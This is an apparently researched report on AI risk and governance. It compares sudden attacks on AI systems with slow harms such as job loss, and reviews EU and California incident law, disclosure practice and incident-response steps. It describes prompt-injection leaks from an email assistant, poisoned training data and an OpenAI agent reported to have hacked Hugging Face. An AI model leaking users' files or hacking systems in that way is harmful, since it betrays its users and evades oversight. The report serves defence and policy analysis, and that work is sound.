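*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. On the "decisive" route, an extremely capable AI system causes the catastrophe abruptly. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse that a healthier society would have avoided.

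Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake media have destroyed much of the public's trust, and a few technology companies hold most of the AI capability. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and distrust makes it very hard to restore order. This well-known account of slow risk ends with a sudden attack, which does so much damage because of the slow changes that came before it.

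In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs may organise, elect different governments or refuse to use the products, any of which could slow or reverse the process. Conflict could also make the process change abruptly. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail, even if its finances were sound.

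Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The dispute is about how strong the resistance would be, which nobody has a good way to measure in advance. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason not to assume that a slow risk will leave decades to respond, but it doesn't show that large-scale disempowerment is unlikely.

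The evidence for these accounts also differs in kind from the evidence for attacks. Researchers can demonstrate a prompt injection on a real product in an afternoon. The case for the catastrophic versions of slow risk rests on arguments about incentives and comparisons with history, and no experiment can settle it.

### What EU law calls systemic

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, and anyone who takes it to mean slow harm will misread the law. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, quote the full definition, which has three parts:

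- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can do a wide range of tasks.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.
- It must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies and products that use the models.

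The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions neither speed nor intent. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes threats to democratic processes, which may build up slowly. But it also includes major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. It lists model security among the factors that influence systemic risk.

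Systemic risk has yet another meaning in banking, where it is the risk that a whole system breaks down through its internal connections, as when one bank's failure brings down others (Carey, 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*). The Act's meaning is wider because it also covers harm that arises from AI's interaction with society. Carey considers the Act's concept so open-ended that it creates legal uncertainty and leaves the companies that build the models to decide much of what counts as a systemic risk.

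Academic papers usually use "systemic risk" to mean slow harm. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories of systemic risk, which they say tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. One category is "security", but it covers cyber warfare, arms races and instability between countries, so it is not equivalent to attacks on AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, so the term does not always mean slow harm, even in academic use.

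The first public tests of the EU rules have involved sudden events. The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, days before the Commission gained these powers.

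On 11 September, a Commission spokesman who was asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents said that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the EU AI Act's reporting rules do not automatically cover a sudden incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that developers had to report the Hugging Face incident but may not have to report future ones.

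A voluntary EU code of practice specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The four do not include job loss or attacks on AI systems, although CSET lists protecting the model among the duties the code covers. The code thus treats the model's security mainly as a way of preventing other harms.

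A leak from one firm's email assistant would almost certainly not be a systemic risk under the Act, because it would barely affect the EU market. A flaw that let attackers steal the files of thousands of firms might be. But a lawyer could still object that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, since weaker models also follow instructions in text from strangers. Carey also points out that the Act regulates models separately from the systems built on them, so a dangerous system can escape close oversight. This gap matters for security because an assistant's weakness comes from its model, tools and permissions combined. A risk assessment that uses the word "systemic" should state whether it means the legal, financial or general sense.

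### The two kinds of risk compared

The table compares a typical attack with job loss, using the properties that matter most for deciding what to do.

| | Attack on an AI system | Job loss through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone exploits a weakness | Many employers make decisions that suit each of them |
| Onset | Often seconds to days after the trigger | Usually years, with no clear trigger |
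| Identifiable attacker | Yes in principle, though investigators may never find out who | None |
| Evidence | Logs, hostile inputs, altered files, tests that reproduce the attack | Trends in employment and wages, with room for dispute about the cause |
| Who can repair it | The developer, operator or supplier of the system | Governments, employers and workers' organisations together |
| What repair looks like | A patch, fewer permissions, a retrained model | Taxes, income support, rules on which decisions people must make |
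| Reversibility | Operators can often restore the system, but nobody can take back leaked data | Some people find new work, but lost skills and bargaining power may take decades to recover, if they do |

The rows for cause and attacker separate attacks from slow systemic and structural risks most reliably. Onset is less reliable, because some attacks, such as copying a model through disguised accounts, can take years. Reversibility hardly separates them, because some attacks, such as the theft of medical records, can't be undone, while a government can reverse some systemic harms, such as some job losses, if it acts early enough.

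The row on who can repair the problem is the most useful in practice. A company that finds its assistant leaks files can act the same day without asking anyone, but a company that regrets its part in rising unemployment can change very little by itself, as the employer in the city example found.

### Policy tools for slow risks

No alert goes out when a slow risk becomes serious, so governments have to decide beforehand what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of national income that go to AI and to labour, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely read or watched material AI produces. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of new laws, since people lose influence over rules they can't understand.

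Measurement alone changes nothing, so they also propose rules that reserve certain critical decisions for people, limits on what AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on AI revenue, which would redistribute income and subsidise human work in important sectors.

Suppose a person does a job for $60,000 a year and an AI system can do it for $20,000. With a tax of $10,000 on the system, the employer still saves $30,000 by replacing the person. The tax raises money for people who lose their jobs but doesn't save many jobs. A tax above $40,000 would remove the saving but also give the employer a strong reason to hide the system or move the work abroad. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them together.

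Redistribution can also move the problem elsewhere. If most citizens live on state payments, they depend on the state's goodwill, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and they say that nobody has a convincing plan for the whole problem.

For sudden catastrophes from very capable AI, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight and a rapid emergency response. For catastrophes that result from accumulating harm, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for trouble that builds up across many banks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that regulators often lack the staff and skills for this work. According to Stan, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect.

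A power to recall a model is useful when one model is dangerous, but it would do little about job loss because employers could switch to another model within weeks. Chin reaches a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control, which has no single defining event to prevent. Much of the work would instead have to go into managing how AI enters society and meeting people's basic needs.

### When a weakness cannot be fully repaired

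Evidence from RAND, an American research organisation, indicates that the weakness behind an attack can often be only partly repaired, whereas the comparison so far assumes that somebody can repair it. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (July 2026), Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues examined generative AI systems component by component, from the training data to the interface where users type, and identified 31 classes of vulnerability, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws.

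An ordinary flaw is usually a coding mistake that a programmer can find and correct. Many of the 31 classes arise from how models learn from data, so they can persist across model versions, and a software update may reduce them without removing them. Alhajjar and colleagues rate training data as the greatest overall risk, because poisoned or unverified data can create lasting weaknesses that spread to every deployment of a model. They advise developers to treat certain vulnerabilities as "structural risks rather than patchable bugs" and to manage them through system design, limits on use and constant monitoring.

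This advice seriously challenges the separation of attacks from slow risks. If a weakness is permanent and nearly every product has it, it hardly matters who attacks. Suppose 50 criminal groups each have an independent 10% chance of getting files out of a company's assistant in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5%, and arresting one group lowers it only to 99.4%. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, this risk looks structural, and the group that succeeds is like the skier who happened to set off the avalanche.

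The two are hard to separate partly because "structural" has two meanings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it for incentives among people and organisations, while the RAND study uses it for weaknesses inherent in the way a machine-learning system works. A system can have such weaknesses without any unhealthy competition among its developers. Kilian worked on the RAND study and has also written about structural risk, which may explain the shared vocabulary. The RAND advice applies only to certain vulnerabilities, so it does not imply that attacks in general are structural risks.

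An attack can happen quickly even if the weakness it exploits is permanent. An assistant may be unable to tell its user's wishes from a stranger's text for as long as the product exists, but the stranger's message arrives at a particular minute, and files may be stolen two hours later. A company that records only the message will delete it and close the case, although the next one will work just as well. If it records only the weakness, nobody has a reason to hurry when a hostile message is already in the inbox. The company should therefore keep one record of the weakness, with no repair date, and another of the event, with the times when the message arrived and the files were taken.

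The company can also do more than the police in this example. If it blocks the assistant from sending data out, and the block works, the chance of this kind of leak falls from 99.5% to zero, whatever the 50 groups do. Because one organisation's decision makes such a large difference, the risk to that company is not structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, even though nobody can fix the model.

This reply is weaker when competition prevents the company from acting. If customers want assistants that send email and rival products offer them, a supplier that removes the feature may lose its customers. Every supplier may then keep the feature, even though they all know it is dangerous. The resulting leaks are still attacks, but a rule that applies to every supplier would probably prevent more of them than asking each supplier to be careful.

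### How slow conditions feed fast events

Competition and convenience can also lead many firms to depend on the same model. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an attack. The expected total loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year, whether or not the firms share a model.

If the attacks are independent, about ten firms suffer a loss in a typical year. The total loss is between $4 million and $16 million in about 96% of years and exceeds $20 million in less than 0.2% of years. If all the firms use one model and an attacker can exploit the same flaw in every copy, they instead have a 1% chance of losing $1 billion at once and a 99% chance of losing nothing.

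| Arrangement | Chance of any loss in a year | Total when losses occur | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent risks | Almost 100% | Usually $4 million to $16 million | $10 million |
| Two models with separate flaws, 500 firms each | About 2% | $500 million, or very rarely $1 billion | $10 million |
| One shared flaw | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |

An insurer that covered all 1,000 firms and held $20 million in reserve would be safe in nearly every year under the first arrangement. Under the last, it would probably pay nothing for many years and then be able to cover only 2% of the losses.

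No firm could see this change by assessing itself, because its expected loss is $10,000 a year in every row. Each firm could therefore reasonably choose the most popular model, particularly if it is also the cheapest or best. Only someone who looks at many firms together, such as an insurer, a regulator or the model's supplier, could see the danger. This is close to systemic risk in the financial sense. The risk builds up slowly without an attacker, but the loss would be sudden and somebody would have caused it deliberately.

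Using two models halves the loss that a single flaw can cause, but roughly doubles the chance that some loss occurs. The benefit also depends on the models having different flaws. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had worked on the most resistant model often worked on the others. Firms with different suppliers may therefore share more of the risk than one would expect from their contracts.

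Job loss can make an attack worse too. Suppose a hospital replaces most of its appointment staff with an AI system over five years. If someone attacks the system in the sixth year, the hospital can switch it off in a minute, but few people remember how to book appointments by hand. Kulveit and colleagues describe an earlier stage of this process, in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace.

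Fast events can also affect slow conditions. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, breaches of household devices that at first seem isolated gradually erode digital security in general. A single leak is one company's problem, but thousands of leaks over several years could make people unwilling to trust any online record. An incident can also produce the kind of resistance that Jedlička thinks the slow accounts leave out. For example, a hack by an AI agent could lead regulators to use powers they would otherwise have left unused.

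### A rule for mixed cases

An assessor can handle a case with both fast and slow elements in four steps:

1. Ask whether someone exploited, or could exploit, a weakness in an AI system or in something it depends on. If so, record an AI security risk, however slowly the harm builds up. If not, leave the case out of that category, however sudden the harm was.
2. Record the weakness and the trigger separately, with their own dates and a person responsible for each.
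3. Ask whether similar harm would be about as likely if this attacker had stayed away and this operator had taken sensible precautions. If so, add an entry for the slow condition behind it, such as competition or dependence on one supplier, and send it to someone who can influence many organisations.
4. Count the loss from an attack only once, under the security entry. The entry for the slow condition should include only harm that the condition causes in other ways.

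The table applies the rule to five cases.

| Case | AI security risk? | Entry for a slow condition? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes one firm's assistant leak files | Yes | Only if competition or dependence keeps firms from limiting the assistant |
| Attackers use one flaw against 1,000 firms that share a model | Yes | Yes, for dependence on one model |
| A developer copies a rival's model over two years through disguised accounts | Yes, although it is slow | Possibly, for competition among developers |
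| Engineers switch off a test car's emergency brake under commercial pressure | No, because nobody exploited a weakness | Yes, for the pressure to take risks |
| Employers gradually replace staff with AI | No | Yes |

Classifying the attack on power grids in Kasirzadeh's scenario requires knowing what the attackers exploited. If they exploited a weakness in AI systems that ran the grids, the attack is an AI security risk. If they used AI only as a tool to break into ordinary control software, it belongs with other cyberattacks. Either way, the distrust and unstable markets that turned blackouts into a collapse need a separate entry, because repairing the grids would not remove them.

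## Responding when an attack is found

A company may learn of a weakness from a researcher's report or from signs that somebody has already used it. Either way, it needs to limit the system's permissions, revoke exposed credentials, keep the logs, find out how the attack worked, fix the weakness, retest, and notify the people affected. Limiting permissions comes first because the same attack may work again, and replacing a password does little good while the assistant can still leak the new one.

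### Seven steps for the email assistant

In the earlier timeline, the assistant leaked files on 20 April and the company noticed on 2 May. Suppose the company has 5,000 workers and doesn't yet know how the files got out.

| Step | The choice | A sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | Switch the assistant off, or leave it on with no way to send data out | The network log still shows it contacting unfamiliar addresses |
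| Revoke credentials | Replace everything the assistant could reach, or only what is known to have leaked | Somebody logs in with an old credential |
| Keep the logs | Store the full text the model read, or only times and addresses | The records show that a file left, but not what the model had just read |
| Find the path | Search one mailbox, or all 5,000 | Nobody can reproduce the leak on a copy of the system |
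| Repair | Change the model, a filter or the permissions | A reworded message still works, or the assistant fails at ordinary tasks |
| Retest | Repeat the old attack, or also have someone look for new ones | The team declares success after a handful of runs |
| Notify | Tell people now, with gaps, or wait for the full story | A client hears about it from someone else |

Switching the assistant off is the safer first step while nobody knows how the data left. In the ReLeak case there were three routes out, so a company that blocked only one would have left two open. But during a shutdown, workers who can't wait may paste client files into a personal chatbot. Once the company has found and closed every route, it can turn summaries back on with a warning that they may be unreliable.

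The company should replace the assistant's own credentials the same day. It should also search the leaked files for passwords, because people keep them in ordinary documents.

Responders should first pause the automatic deletion of logs, which takes a minute. The most useful record is the complete input to the model, which ordinary logs often leave out, together with the model's version, its tool requests and the outgoing traffic. The input contains the private data the attacker wanted, so few people should have access to the copy. Investigators also need the hostile email itself, stored where no AI tool will read it. If an analyst asks an assistant to summarise the evidence, that assistant may follow the attacker's instructions too.

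Investigators tracing the attack's path should search every mailbox and look for similar messages, since an attacker who wrote to one worker probably wrote to others. They shouldn't give up quickly if they can't reproduce the leak. If the right message works 5% of the time, ten runs with it will all fail about 60% of the time. Investigators need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once.

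Notification comes last in the list but often can't wait for the other steps. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A company that noticed the leak on the morning of 2 May would have until the morning of 5 May, the day of its repair in the example. The regulation allows the company to supply details in stages, so the first notice should say what it doesn't know yet rather than offer a reassuring guess that it may later have to withdraw.

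A company should also start by closing the outgoing routes when someone reports a weakness but there is no sign of an attack. If the researcher who found the weakness on 10 April had told the company, and the company had closed the routes that day, the message of 20 April would have leaked nothing. The company should still search its logs for earlier use of the weakness, but it can keep its existing credentials if a thorough search finds nothing.

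### Why a repair may not hold

A model has no faulty line of code to correct, so, according to the RAND study, an update may reduce a weakness without removing it. The options for the email assistant are to retrain the model, add a filter or change the permissions.

Retraining changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Suppose the developer trains the assistant to ignore instructions in emails, and the attack's success rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, but the assistant also starts to ignore 2% of the requests its users want it to act on, such as a manager's message asking for a form. A company with 10,000 legitimate requests a day would get 200 new failures a day to protect against a message that may arrive twice a month. That could be worthwhile for a law firm, but probably not for a garden centre. The developer has to rerun its tests of ordinary performance to find out what the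 retraining made worse, and a customer who only rents the model has to wait for the developer to do this.

A filter is much quicker to install, but one written to catch the stranger's message may stop only that wording, and attackers who adapt have beaten far more general filters. Such a filter is still a reasonable stopgap against copies of the message already in circulation. Cutting permissions doesn't depend on how the message is worded, and the company can usually do it without the developer's help.

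Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are even harder to fix. A developer that hosts its own model can replace it for every customer in a day. A developer that has released the weights can publish a better version, but it can't delete the old copies or make anyone switch. Other companies may also have built products on the flawed version, and the developer may not know who they are.

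A model's answers vary, so a retest has to repeat the attack many times. The table is for an attack that worked in 5% of runs before the repair and never works in the retest. The last column uses the earlier rule of thumb for trials with no failures.

| Runs in the retest | Chance of this result if the repair did nothing | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | About 15% |
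| 100 | 0.6% | About 3% |
| 3,000 | Practically zero | About 0.1% |

Twenty clean runs are therefore almost no evidence that a repair worked. Even 3,000 cover only the wording that the team tested, so the team should also retest with reworded versions of the attack and include a tester who knows what the repair was. A supplier may change a hosted model without the customer asking, and the customer should rerun the whole set after each change.

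### Where AI flaws fit badly in the CVE system

Security researchers have an established routine for reporting flaws in ordinary software. The finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor gets an agreed time to repair the flaw, and then the details become public. The flaw usually gets a number in the CVE catalogue, which dates from 1999, and a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10. A related list, CWE, describes general types of weakness.

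*Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) argues that adapting this routine to AI systems is "doomed to fail" because the routine relies on several assumptions that don't hold for them.

The standard process for recording software vulnerabilities assumes that a flaw belongs to a particular piece of software, which other people can inspect. Evasion attacks can affect almost any model that takes inputs, so a record stating that one more model is vulnerable adds little information. Outsiders often can't check the claim because developers keep their models and data secret. It may also be impossible to prove whether the cause was bad training data, reused weights or faulty code.

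The private waiting period before disclosure relies on the vendor being able to repair the flaw in time, but many attacks on large models have no reliable defence. The usual response also depends on flaws being rare enough for engineers, lawyers and press officers to discuss each one. Attacks on AI can vary with every input, so a thousand reworded emails could mean a thousand incidents.

Severity is also hard to score, because companies adapt one model to very different uses. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a vision system confuse red and green. In a self-driving car that could kill someone, while at a supermarket checkout the system might mix up two kinds of apple. A single severity score would be wrong for at least one of these uses.

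EchoLeak received a CVE number and a severity score of 9.3, and Microsoft closed the route it used, so "doomed" is too strong. The CVE catalogue seems to work well enough for a specific way of extracting data from a specific product, but not for the model's tendency to follow instructions in untrusted text.

Since nearly every model is known to have weaknesses, Bieringer and colleagues want reports to concentrate on the ones attackers exploit in practice. Under their proposal, reports would be easy to file and would reuse documents that developers already write, but would contain more information than a CVE record, including the exact version of the model and data. They would also trace the attacker's steps, because "model stealing" may mean sending a model a million queries or copying one file, and the remedies are different. An independent body would oversee the reporting and advise the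 organisations involved.

For secret models, the paper suggests finding the cause of an incident and demonstrating it on a public model with other data. The company with the email assistant could build an invented mailbox, connect it to a public model, and show that a certain kind of message makes the model request an outside address. Other suppliers could then test their own products, and no client's file would leave the company. This works only if the investigators have identified the right cause, which the paper says may be hard or impossible.

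One proposal would replace the waiting period with a "disclosure dataset". Organisations would collect hostile inputs and share them in batches for developers to use the next time they strengthen their systems. This would spread the cost of preparing the data, but attackers would want the data too. The Gray Swan competition found that many attacks carry over from one model to another, so attackers could use a public dataset to do real damage before the slower developers had used it. Sharing it only with vetted developers would reduce that danger, but would leave out some small firms that need the help.

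Few existing incident databases could do this job. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine and found that only one concentrates on AI security, and it contains few incidents. Three of the nine accept direct submissions. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for the attacker's intent and how the system failed, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports contain only the basic facts.

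Vendors can also decline to act on a report. Infosecurity Magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had refused to fix a zero-click flaw in its Claude assistant's desktop extensions. When a vendor and a researcher disagree about whether something is a flaw, customers have to decide whether to limit the product's permissions.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI models have become very good at finding flaws in ordinary software, and this is putting pressure on the same routine. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give the makers of other people's software less time before it publishes what it finds. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the changes, which apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027:

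| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Calling in an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch is available | 45 days | 30 days |

The limit for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting stays at seven days. Anthropic argues that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw won't stay private for three months. It also argues that models can now help write the repair. It will agree to longer timetables for flaws that take more time to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a shared technical standard. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic reports to others, and doesn't change how Anthropic handles reports about Claude.

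Thirty days would have been far too short to fix some of the AI flaws described earlier. Microsoft took between 90 and 150 days to repair EchoLeak, so if the details had been published after thirty days, attackers could have read them for at least two months while customers were still exposed. Fixes for ordinary software often take just as long. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to Moody's, even flaws that attackers exploit typically take three months to patch.

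Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws, shows how large the backlog of unfixed flaws can get. The company keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports, mostly to volunteers who maintain free software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. On 2 November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, about 4% of the total, while the other 4,866 had gone to maintainers without a recorded fix. AI found these flaws in ordinary programs, so the count doesn't measure how many AI systems have unrepaired weaknesses.

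In the eight weeks before that date, the programme's total grew by 11,813 findings and the number of fixes by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). This comparison is too harsh, because most findings are candidates that no person has checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had looked at only 6,376 of them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism, considers part of it a misreading, and points out that the ledger omits repairs Microsoft or Cisco make quietly to their own products.

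The ledger also lags behind Anthropic's own count. Garrity (2026) noticed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger showed 202 fixes in September, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. By the end of November, Anthropic counted confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is 12%, three times the ledger's share. If the September and November figures measure the same thing, maintainers are fixing about 17 flaws a week and at that rate would need five years to fix the rest.

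Part of the delay comes from checking reports, and false alarms leave volunteer maintainers less time for real flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 examined so far, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine still awaited a verdict. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

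Companies that own the code and employ people to repair it have done better than free software projects. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. The main limit seems to be the number of skilled people with authority over the code, and free software is short of them.

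The software around AI systems also has a backlog of unfixed flaws. Researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in programs built on MCP, the standard for connecting AI systems to tools. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that five had been fixed and many of the others had not. A company that uses such connectors shouldn't assume a flaw is gone because somebody reported it months ago.

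### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate security duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps to choose job applicants, and for the largest general-purpose models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, including by poisoning and evasion. Article 55 requires the makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect those models against attack and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

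Amendments in July 2026, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules, largely because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one standard had appeared by then, on quality management, and that the rest were still in development. These are the dates now in force:

| Date | What applies |
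|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Security and incident duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; most other rules, including Article 73 on serious incidents |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Cybersecurity and other duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
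| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The amendments postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, though they did not postpone Article 73 by name. They also exempted most systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Article 73 therefore seems unlikely to bind any provider before December 2027.

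A "serious incident" must also involve harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A dangerous weakness that nobody has used doesn't count, so EchoLeak would not have qualified. The email assistant would not normally be a high-risk system either, and the company would report its leak under data protection law instead.

The European Union's bans of December 2026 come closest to a legal duty to respond to jailbreaks. A provider whose image generator could foreseeably make the banned material needs reasonable safeguards. If users get round them, the EU expects the provider to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The recital gives open-source releases as an example, apparently because nobody can recall published weights.

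Another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, governs reports of flaws that attackers have exploited without causing harm. It covers software sold as a product, including AI, but many purely hosted services fall outside it. Its 2024 text requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. A high-risk AI system that meets the act's security requirements will also count as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the two overlap.

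California's rules are narrower. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft of even its most capable model under that heading until someone was hurt or killed.
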